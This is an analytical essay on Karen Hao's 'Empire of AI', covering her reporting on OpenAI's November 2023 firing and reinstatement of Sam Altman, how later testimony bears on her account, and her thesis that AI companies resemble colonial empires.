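# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" and her reporting on the OpenAI board crisis

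## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what did Hao first report?

*Empire of AI*, published by Penguin Press in May 2025, is the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The book reconstructs at length the board crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. Hao had followed the company since 2019 and was already working on the book when the board fired Altman. She and Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, published a first account of what led to the firing before Altman returned.

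### Who could fire Altman

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit rather than for shareholders. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Backers committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. In an interview soon after the crisis, Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao traced the shift away from this plan to Ilya Sutskever, a researcher recruited from Google who became chief scientist. Sutskever held that the field already had the techniques it needed and should feed them ever more data and computer chips, which is expensive. Musk then tried to take the organisation over, failed, and left in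 early 2018, withdrawing the money he had promised.

So in 2019 the charity created a subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI capped what its first investors could earn at 100 times their stake, with anything beyond that going to the charity, hence the name "capped-profit". The charity's directors kept control of the whole. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board. (OpenAI has since changed this arrangement. Under OpenAI's *Our structure*, announced in October 2025, the charity is a foundation that holds ordinary shares in the business and still appoints its directors.)

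By November 2023 several senior directors had left, often citing conflicts of interest, and six remained. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked for the company, where Brockman was both president and chairman of the board. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority required four votes, so if Altman and Brockman opposed a decision, the outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to act.

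### The five days

OpenAI (2023) announced on Friday 17 November that Altman would leave. The directors wrote that they had concluded after a review that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered their work. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to stay on as an employee. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that he quit within hours. Three senior researchers also left.

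The staff had no warning. Hao told Big Think that their confusion turned to fear when Brockman left, and then to anger as the days passed without an explanation. Many sincerely believed they were working for the good of humanity and thought the directors owed them a reason. They also had money at stake. Citing Bloomberg, Hao put average pay at roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year, perhaps 60% of it in stock that would be worth nothing if the company collapsed. Some employees had bought houses counting on that income, and others held visas that depended on the job.

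The board then appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to run a new AI research unit, in a statement quoted in the essayist Gwern's bibliography on Altman. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Altman. It had more than seven hundred signatures within three days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review newsletter *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023); Hao put the workforce at about 770. The signatories alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who had told Altman of the firing, according to Brockman, changed sides.

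Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November (Fortune, 2023). Murati returned to her old post, and Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat. The new directors also promised an independent review of the events and hired the law firm WilmerHale for it in December, according to an update to Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

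### Hao's earlier work on OpenAI

Hao first went to OpenAI in August 2019, for *MIT Technology Review*. The capped-profit company was a few months old, and Microsoft had just made its first investment. She spent three days in the office and interviewed Brockman and Sutskever. She later recalled that they sincerely believed they had found a way to raise money without compromising the mission.

Hao's profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), opened with the employees' annual vote on when AGI would arrive. Half of them predicted fifteen years or less. In the office, Hao found "a misalignment" between what the company said publicly and how it behaved in private, a phrase quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). OpenAI had begun by promising to share its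 research, code and patents. *OpenAI Under Fire* summarised Hao's account as saying that the search for funds and talent had steadily drawn the organisation away from those principles. Some critics called the hundredfold cap on returns a ploy. Hao has since said that the company would not speak to her for about three years after the profile.

She moved to *The Wall Street Journal* and was covering Chinese technology from Hong Kong when ChatGPT came out. Its success led her to return to covering AI and to write a book. By November 2023 she had left the *Journal* to work on the book full time, and was also writing for *The Atlantic*.

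### "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI"

Hao and Warzel's article appeared on Sunday 19 November, two days after the firing and three before the deal that ended the crisis. It drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI*, a Tech Policy Press interview with Hao (Hendrix, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison recommended the article the next day and noted that Hao's research for her book had contributed to it (Willison, 2023). That research probably explains how two reporters could publish so much from inside the company over one weekend.

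Hao and Warzel argued that the firing ended a power struggle that had reached a crisis a year earlier with the release of ChatGPT, which they wrote "sent OpenAI in polar-opposite directions". Hao told Hendrix that the company's hybrid structure had attracted two kinds of recruit. Some came to build and sell products. Others came because they trusted the nonprofit to stop the selling if it ever became dangerous, and many of these feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Her book later called the two camps Boomers and Doomers. When ChatGPT reached 100 million users, each side took this as proof that it had been right. The commercial side saw people using the technology imaginatively and wanted to release more of it. The fearful side saw abuse that nobody had prepared for, and reasoned that a company unable to foresee a product's popularity could hardly foresee its dangers.

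They presented the rift as an old one, which ChatGPT made more consequential. In 2019, Altman had written to staff about "tribes" within the company. Hao told Big Think that a serious split occurred in 2020 over how and when to sell access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model. Dario Amodei, a senior scientist who wanted more safety work first, left with a large part of his team to found the rival company Anthropic.

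The evidence begins with the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which OpenAI's leaders had presented to staff as a "low-key research preview". Many employees who were not working on it, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, one employee described a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days. On-the-record statements support this part of the story. When ChatGPT turned one, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with the next model, GPT-4, and his colleague William Fedus insisted that the "research preview" label had been sincere. Teo quotes both in *ChatGPT just turned one*. The episode shows that OpenAI badly misjudged demand, but later events are better evidence of whether it was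 also careless about safety.

Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI then came under strain, as it had not staffed itself for a mass product. Managers moved people on the already small trust-and-safety team, which deals with abuse by users, from other kinds of abuse to one pressing problem. Some employees struggled with their mental health. Communication was so poor that people learned a colleague had been dismissed when the person's name disappeared from Slack, the office messaging service. One source told the reporters that the company "could no longer make a case for being an idealistic research lab" because it now had customers waiting.

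The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 deepened the dispute. The alignment team, which worked to make models follow instructions and avoid producing abuse or confident falsehoods, was unhappy with how fast the company had launched GPT-4 and built it into other products. Many of its members thought their safety work on the model had been insufficient. Altman and Brockman pressed for more commercial releases, while Sutskever grew more worried about whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission. This is the most important evidence in the article because it connects the staff's complaints to a division among the directors.

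Other outlets repeated stories about Sutskever's behaviour. At the company's 2022 holiday party, he led employees in a chant of "feel the AGI". At a leadership retreat in 2023, he burned a wooden effigy that he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, one that works against human interests. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023) attributes this account to two people familiar with the event. These stories prove little about the board's vote. Hao described Sutskever more mildly to Hendrix, as a man who had believed things with "a religious fervor" since his student days, and whom colleagues also knew as a gentle soul and the "chief emoji officer".

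Hao thought the affair mattered because a handful of people had fought over a technology that would affect everyone, while the public could only watch. She called Nadella "the hidden king in all of this", because his job offers protected Microsoft's access to the technology whoever won. She did not think a new board would end the conflict. She told Big Think that nobody agrees on what AGI is or what would be good for humanity, so people interpret the mission according to their own beliefs and the battles will recur. She called for regulation and much wider public participation in decisions about AI.

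### What the article could not know

It is harder to show that the rift led to the firing. Ten employees could describe the quarrels around them, but the board had not told the staff why it acted. The directors publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour and mentioned the mission, but did not write that he had moved too fast or neglected safety. Willison thought the article strongly supported the theory that disagreement over speed and safety had caused the firing. The article did make that theory plausible, but it contained no account from anyone involved in the decision.

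On 22 November, the day of the deal, Hao told Hendrix that she had "absolutely no idea" why the board had fired Altman, and that she could not tell whether Sutskever had started the move or only delivered the message. She told Big Think that everyone was "still completely in the dark", though she thought the clash between the nonprofit's purpose and the commercial push had very likely played a strong part. She also said in that interview that the directors had felt the company was no longer headed in a direction that fitted the mission, which went somewhat further than the evidence allowed.

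Other explanations also circulated. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough called Q*, a system said to do basic mathematics. OpenAI told Hao that this had nothing to do with the board's decision. CJR relayed reports of a more personal conflict, in which Altman had confronted Toner over an academic paper he considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, and had allegedly tried to remove her from the board.

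The directors' specific complaints came out only later. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of subsequent reporting, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to find that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment vehicle, though he said he did not benefit from it. Murati, whom they named to replace him, had voiced doubts about his leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever had begun documenting his conduct. Hao and Warzel had none of this information on 19 November. Two of the complaints concern safety procedures, but the directors' objection was that Altman kept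 the board misinformed, which is closer to the wording of their statement than to a dispute over how fast to build AI.

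## How does the book explain the firing and return, and do later records agree?

*Empire of AI* explains how the directors reached their decision, which the 2023 article did not. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes a line saying the book draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", plus correspondence and documents. Hendrix gave the same two numbers when he interviewed Hao about the book. Half of the interviews were with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to the introduction to a talk with Hao transcribed on Coconote. The Nation (2025) lists company memos and Slack messages among her materials and notes that she had little direct access to the company. OpenAI and Altman declined to take part, so the book presents their side mostly through internal documents and colleagues' recollections. Much of the story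 also consists of private calls between two people, and the dialogue from those calls depends on someone's memory or notes.

Readers can now check Hao's account against several other sources. OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, and Toner gave her own account that May. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* covered the same events in *The Optimist* (2025). Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (2026) obtained internal documents for their *New Yorker* article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* Musk also sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the charity's mission. Sutskever, Murati and Toner gave sworn testimony in that case, which went to trial in spring 2026.

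### Sutskever's loss of faith

*The Atlantic* ran an adapted excerpt from the book in May 2025. It opens in the summer of 2023, when Sutskever thought AGI was imminent and had begun spending half his time on safety, according to the passages in Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*. He began a sentence to colleagues with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what he meant. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, Sutskever explained that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI and that going inside would be optional. The wording comes from a researcher who was present. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) repeated that researcher's opinion that Sutskever belonged to a group who expected AGI to bring "literally a rapture". This is a colleague's reading of his beliefs, and he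 may not have put it that way himself. The story is relevant to the firing only because it shows how soon Sutskever thought it would matter who ran OpenAI.

In Hao's account, Sutskever lost faith in Altman because he thought Altman's way of managing people was slowing research and left the company unable to make sound decisions about safety. A summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki connects the complaint about research to Jakub Pachocki, a scientist who was rising in the research division while Sutskever felt undermined. Altman dealt with the rivalry indirectly. Sutskever confirmed this part when lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025. According to the partial record in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

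*The New Yorker* adds detail on the second ground. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the real share at one to two per cent, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

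The records fit Hao's account less well on when Sutskever turned against Altman. In her chapter on the autumn of 2023, Sutskever raises the subject indirectly in calls to Toner and hesitates to say that Altman may have to go. Under oath, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible for most of that time. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. At the trial he added that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

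In the book, Sutskever and Murati come across as reluctant to speak up, and their reluctance makes them more believable to Toner. Sutskever may well have been nervous, but he had wanted Altman removed for a long time, and some of his caution was probably tactical.

### Murati's complaints and the Sutskever memos

In Hao's account, Murati's grievances came from running the company day to day. She would work out what OpenAI could realistically deliver to Microsoft, then discover that Altman had privately agreed to something larger or faster. When she gave him candid feedback, he turned cold. In late September 2023 she met Toner for coffee in Washington and mentioned that Altman was pushing the company to release products so fast that something bad could happen. Later she warned Toner more directly not to let all the board's information come from Altman. Murati's video testimony broadly supports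 this account. She said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

The book also describes dossiers and screenshots that she and Sutskever gave to the outside directors. In his deposition, Sutskever said that after he had talked to the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then compiled the main document, which runs to 52 pages and begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three directors, by disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination."

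He wrote a second memo, about Brockman, which may be why Farrow and Marantz describe some seventy pages of material on Altman and Brockman. They found no "smoking gun" in it, and neither did Hao. The memos list smaller complaints, such as claims that Altman offered the same job to two people or told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream. Each could look like ordinary bad management, so the case depends on how many there are.

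The strength of the directors' case also depends on who supplied the evidence, and Sutskever's deposition damages that case more than anything in the book does. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. One passage in his memo, on how Altman had left his previous job at the start-up investor Y Combinator, repeated what Murati said another executive had told her. Sutskever did not ask that executive about it or speak to the others whose experiences he described. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he had not discussed following that up with the directors and did not know whether anybody had.

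In Hao's account, Toner is impressed that senior people seem to be pointing to the same problem independently. But Sutskever and Murati had been talking to each other about removing Altman, and most of his evidence came from her, so the directors had less corroboration than they may have thought. The complaints could still be true, since Murati repeated the core of hers under oath, Sutskever had experienced the Pachocki affair himself, and the directors had their own grievances.

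### The Deployment Safety Board

One of those grievances concerned the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft. According to the *Atlantic* excerpt, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the directors had found that Altman was keeping several things from them, including a violation of the committee's rules. The violation was Microsoft's unapproved test in India.

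Hagey also reported the India episode, and *The New Yorker* added that it came out when an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the record that it "was kind of completely ignored". Three separate reports and a named witness make this one of the best-supported claims in Hao's account.

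The evidence for a related accusation is much weaker, and Hao is right to hedge it. According to the excerpt, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the firing. The Sutskever memo makes a similar accusation in a section on GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model. Its heading accuses Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about the Deployment Safety Board. Questioned in 2025, Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board's review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had believed at the time that he did. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view, so he was admitting that he had not checked rather than retracting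 the accusation.

### The decision to fire him

In late October 2023 Altman called Toner to complain about her academic paper. She sent the board a note explaining it and thought the matter was closed. Then, in Hao's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever asked McCauley and concluded that Altman had misrepresented her. The directors were already discussing whether they could trust what Altman told them, and this gave them another reason for doubt. They came to regard the paper, which got much of the press attention, as a distraction.

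Toner had told much the same story a year before the book came out. She said that after the paper appeared, Altman "started lying to other board members in order to try and push me off" (Fortune, 2024). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hao's chapters follow Toner's side of events so closely that they probably draw on her recollections. Sutskever's testimony is less favorable to the directors. He had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member to publish the paper, had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman, and at one point had supported it. So at least one director besides Altman had been open to her removal, though if Hao is right, Altman attributed that wish to a different director.

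By then the three outsiders were meeting almost daily. Sutskever stayed out of their main discussions so they could make up their own minds, but he had already told them he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". They reasoned that an ordinary software company might survive a chief executive whose colleagues could not rely on his word, but that OpenAI was asking the whole world to trust it. They also concluded that OpenAI could manage without Altman, since Murati already did much of the daily work. They decided to act quickly because a longer inquiry would give Altman time to find out and outmanoeuvre them.

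Later evidence supports Hao's account of the central reason for the firing. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors who voted for it had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". At the trial, she said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). Hao gives the same two complaints in her chapter on the decision.

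OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety. That conflicts with the theory that the board acted to slow down AI, which was the natural reading of Hao's 2023 article. Big Think still reads the book's opening chapter that way, as the story of an ideological rift. But the later chapters also put trust first. Hao writes that in 2024, after a series of scandals at OpenAI, even some employees began to suspect that Altman's conduct had been the problem all along, as well as the quarrel between Boomers and Doomers. Trust and safety are also hard to separate in this case, because one of the things Altman had kept from the directors was a missed safety review.

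The main disagreement is over whether the loss of trust justified removing Altman. OpenAI's summary found that his conduct did not require his removal. Toner and McCauley answered that deception and resistance to oversight should disqualify anyone from the job. It is hard to give the summary much weight. Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale produced no written report and briefed the directors orally. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefing, which a person with direct knowledge called "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said doubts about the review might make another necessary. Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake". Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had been too far removed from the process to judge it.

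### Why the firing failed

Hao begins her explanation of the failure with the directors' silence. At a staff meeting on the Friday, Sutskever and Murati repeated the phrase about candour and could add nothing to it. The directors thought that giving evidence would expose the people who had supplied it, including their most important source, Murati, whom they had just put in charge. Executives including Kwon and Anna Makanju demanded proof. Brockman resigned and rallied the staff. Murati, who had told the directors she was comfortable with the decision, became less dependable as the anger grew.

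Employees also feared for their stock, some of which they could have sold in a pending share sale. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the board risked controlling a company with no employees. In Hao's account, money was only part of the reason for the revolt, as many employees had also come to think that the mission depended on Altman.

*The New Yorker* provides more evidence for the point about silence. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the firing moments beforehand. Nadella said he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI and a Microsoft director, called around to find out what Altman had done. "We were looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing," he said. The directors' case was made up of many small offences, so their best chance was to explain the pattern, and they had decided not to. Meanwhile,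 Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and, by his own account, spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone.

Sutskever's evidence supports Hao's view that the directors badly misjudged the staff. He denied Hagey's account that he had expected employees to cheer, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", which was nearly as wrong. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also confirmed that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission, a remark the employees' letter had attributed to the board. He recalled her putting it even more directly, and said that he "definitely" disagreed at that point.

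Sutskever also described merger talks that help to explain why he changed sides. That weekend the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it". He remembered the other directors as far more favourable, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In Hao's account, he panicked because he thought he was destroying the company he had wanted to correct. He gave the same reason at the trial, saying he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to save OpenAI. In the deposition he denied having worried about his own shares. He still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. That gives him a reason to favour OpenAI, which makes his evidence against Altman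 more credible.

### Was Hao vindicated?

A journalist who met Hao in London a few days after the trial ended wrote that watching it had made Hao feel vindicated. Hao's own quoted words were more modest: "It was good to see lots of what I had discovered being laid out." The blog Prophecy Update reposted the interview on 30 May 2026.

Hao published her account of the memos, Murati's part in them and the directors' loss of trust months before Sutskever's deposition and a year before the trial, and the people involved later confirmed it under oath. The verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest, because the jury cleared all the defendants on the ground that Musk had sued too late (Tolomia, 2026). The testimony supports Hao's account of what the directors believed, but it also showed that Sutskever had checked little of it. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with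 the truth*, Farrow praised both her work and Hagey's, but he thought nobody had definitively understood the affair before his own investigation.

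## What does the crisis show, in Hao's argument against OpenAI?

Hao told The Intercept (2026) that she had spent years documenting parallels between the AI industry and colonialism, and that she focused her book on OpenAI because its decisions had shaped what people now mean by "AI". She therefore uses the board crisis as evidence for a claim about the whole industry, but a quarrel among six directors is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

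### The empire thesis

Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires on four counts. First, they take resources that belong to other people. They train models on the work of writers and artists without credit or payment, and on photographs that people posted to Flickr without expecting an image generator to learn from them. Their data centres also need land, electricity and fresh water. Altman has said he wants to build 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, which he estimates would cost $10 trillion. New York City uses about 5.5 gigawatts on average. Second, the companies rely on workers whom they pay badly. Third, they employ or fund most AI researchers, which Hao believes lets them steer the science and suppress inconvenient results. Fourth, they claim a mission to bring progress to all of humanity, as the old empires did.

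Her reporting from Kenya connects these points. OpenAI contracted Kenyan workers to help build a filter that would stop its models from producing hateful or violent text. In Scientific American's interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao said that the workers had to read some of the worst material on the internet. OpenAI also prompted its own models to generate more of it, to give the workers a wider range of examples. They suffered the same psychological harm as social media moderators. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, puts one worker's pay at a couple of dollars an hour. The filter was a safety measure for users, but building it harmed people with far less power to refuse.

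In Hao's account, OpenAI's mission also explains its hurry. A "good" empire needs an "evil" one to beat, and for OpenAI that was once Google and is now China. By this reasoning, the wrong side could bring tyranny or extinction if it reaches AGI first, so asking the right side to wait for consent or regulation helps the enemy. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao recounted that Altman used a version of this argument in the Senate that year, when he asked for light regulation so that America could beat China.

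OpenAI benefits because nobody can say exactly what its mission requires. The technical writer Tom Johnson quotes Hao's list of what OpenAI has taken the mission to mean in *Book review of 'Empire of AI' by Karen Hao*, on I'd Rather Be Writing. In 2015 it meant being a nonprofit that published its research. By 2016 Sutskever was writing that it was fine not to share the science. Later it meant raising capital, then racing to release ChatGPT, and by 2024 giving people powerful AI tools free or at a good price. The meaning of AGI changes too. Altman describes it to Congress as something that will cure cancer and to consumers as a wonderful assistant, while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied the term to earnings of $100 billion. This is the best-documented part of Hao's argument because much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own words.

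### Where the crisis fits

Hao opens the book with Altman's firing, in the prologue "A Run for the Throne", and returns to it at length before the last chapter, "A Formula for Empire". She told Democracy Now! that people in both of OpenAI's camps thought AGI was possible and close, and concluded that they should control it. The employees, executives and investors who forced Altman's return could influence the outcome because they had money or labour to withdraw, but the Kenyan workers and the towns that supply data centres with water had no such influence.

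She also sees the crisis as the failure of the nonprofit structure, which she has come to judge more harshly. In the book she writes that the mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism". By late 2025 she was telling Big Think that Musk and Altman had wanted to dominate AI from the start and had dropped the nonprofit form once it got in the way. The crisis fits the book's version better. If the charity had been only a recruiting device, its directors would hardly have had the power to dismiss Altman, or the will to use it. They failed because he had made himself, as Hao puts it, "the linchpin" of everyone's access to money. That supports the narrower conclusion that a charity's legal control over a business is weak when the people who supply the business's money and labour can leave.

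### "Gods and Demons"

Hao explains the origins of the two camps in chapter 10, *Gods and Demons*, which the University of Southern California has posted online. She begins with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation. Its basic tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. As an example, she cites a 2013 paper in which William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, argued that a graduate could do more good by getting rich and donating the money than by working for a charity. He assumed that the donor could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, which makes the donor twenty times as useful. He also assumed that half of the good the graduate would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, which doubles the figure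 to forty. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and the answer depends entirely on them.

EA's founders also looked for problems that were large, solvable and neglected. They settled on global health, factory farming and threats to humanity's survival, including rogue AI. Hao stresses that a threat to survival scores highly under this method no matter how improbable it is, because the loss would include all future generations.

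EA then attracted wealthy donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, financed what became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised between $100 million and $1 billion through his own fund. Funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than twice the average of the previous seven years. Posts on online forums encouraged members to work at the companies that worried them most, and these recruits replenished OpenAI's safety faction after Dario Amodei's group left to found Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, and he went to prison for fraud. Many people in tech then dropped the EA label, but Hao writes that the movement's networks and vocabulary survived. That vocabulary includes "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AGI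 will end in catastrophe.

Her portrait of the movement is hostile. She writes of "dogmas" and "cultlike fervor", and of growing allegations of sexual harassment and abuse. She also calls EA libertarian, though malaria nets and a campaign to abolish factory farming are not obviously libertarian. More seriously, she makes the fear of AI look like a trick of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. Many of the people who hold that fear think the danger is quite likely, which is reason to worry without any special philosophy. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, in a remark that the host of The Diary Of CEO's *AI Whistleblower* read out to Hao.

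EA's opponents called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, at first largely as a joke. They believed there was a moral duty to build and release AI as fast as possible. The two sides became known as Boomers and Doomers, and many people could not tell which side Altman was on. The Doomers were especially aggrieved because their own work had helped make OpenAI a commercial success. Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power, began as a safety project, as did the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers.

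Hao concludes that the camps were "preaching from the same bible" because each treated AGI as nearly inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* agrees that they share an origin, and says the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

Hao does not dismiss OpenAI's warnings about its own technology as simple lies. She told Big Think that she first took such talk for rhetoric, but then met people whose voices trembled as they described how AI could kill their families. When OpenAI withheld its model GPT-2 in 2019, many outside experts called it a publicity stunt. Hao now thinks the Doomers were in charge of that decision and were sincere.

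But she believes sincere fear is useful to the company. She says that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment, he directed their attention to future systems that might escape from data centres. She also thinks he wrote about extinction in 2015 to win over Musk, whose language he closely matched. The resemblance is some evidence for this, but Altman may have agreed with Musk.

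For the same reason, Hao does not side with the directors who fired Altman. She calls the board "more doomer-leaning", and she thinks Doomers also want to keep AI in the hands of people like themselves. She also counts Anthropic, the company the Doomers admired, among the modern empires, according to Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*.

### Does a dispute about honesty support a thesis about empire?

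The directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, but none of Hao's four parallels depends on whether he told the truth. An honest chief executive could have hired the same workers in Kenya and built the same data centres. Hao connects the firing to her argument by saying that Altman told people what they wanted to hear, so that Boomers assured her he was a Boomer and Doomers that he was a Doomer. On this account, the directors lost trust in him partly because they could no longer tell where he stood. This explains some of their complaints, but not the one about his undisclosed stake in an investment fund, which would trouble any board.

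The crisis does support Hao's claim that a small group makes the decisions about AGI. If the directors had won, they would have picked the next chief executive themselves, and they had already discussed handing the leadership to Anthropic. Whichever side won, a few people in San Francisco would have kept trying to build AGI without asking anyone else.

The rest of the thesis depends on her reporting from abroad. Deck finds that reporting compelling but notes that it often recedes while Hao follows events at head office. Johnson objects that Hao draws only one historical parallel in any detail, with the British East India Company, and that AI companies have no armies and must obey national laws. Hao has since extended that parallel, telling Big Think that the US government now resembles the British Crown, which backed the East India Company and eventually took over its possessions. She suggests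 that Washington expects to absorb the AI companies' foreign assets, but says this is a guess.

The economic objection is that Hao mistakes trade for plunder. Andy Masley, who runs Effective Altruism DC, found a thousandfold error in one of her water figures, but he also disputes her framing. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he argues that countries that accept data centres are making an ordinary trade, giving up some water for an industry they can tax. *Asking important questions about AI*, a review in Position Papers, adds that a book about electric cars or wind turbines could describe similar harms. Hao replied to Masley that most of his criticisms were "based in philosophical differences" and did not elaborate.

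Hao had a better answer. In a passage Masley himself quotes, a researcher in Uruguay had to sue the environment ministry to learn how much drinking water Google planned to use. People can hardly agree to a deal when their government hides how much of their water it will take. Still, a secretive deal is far from conquest, and calling it "empire" adds little to the complaint except rhetorical force.

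### Is belief in AGI a religion?

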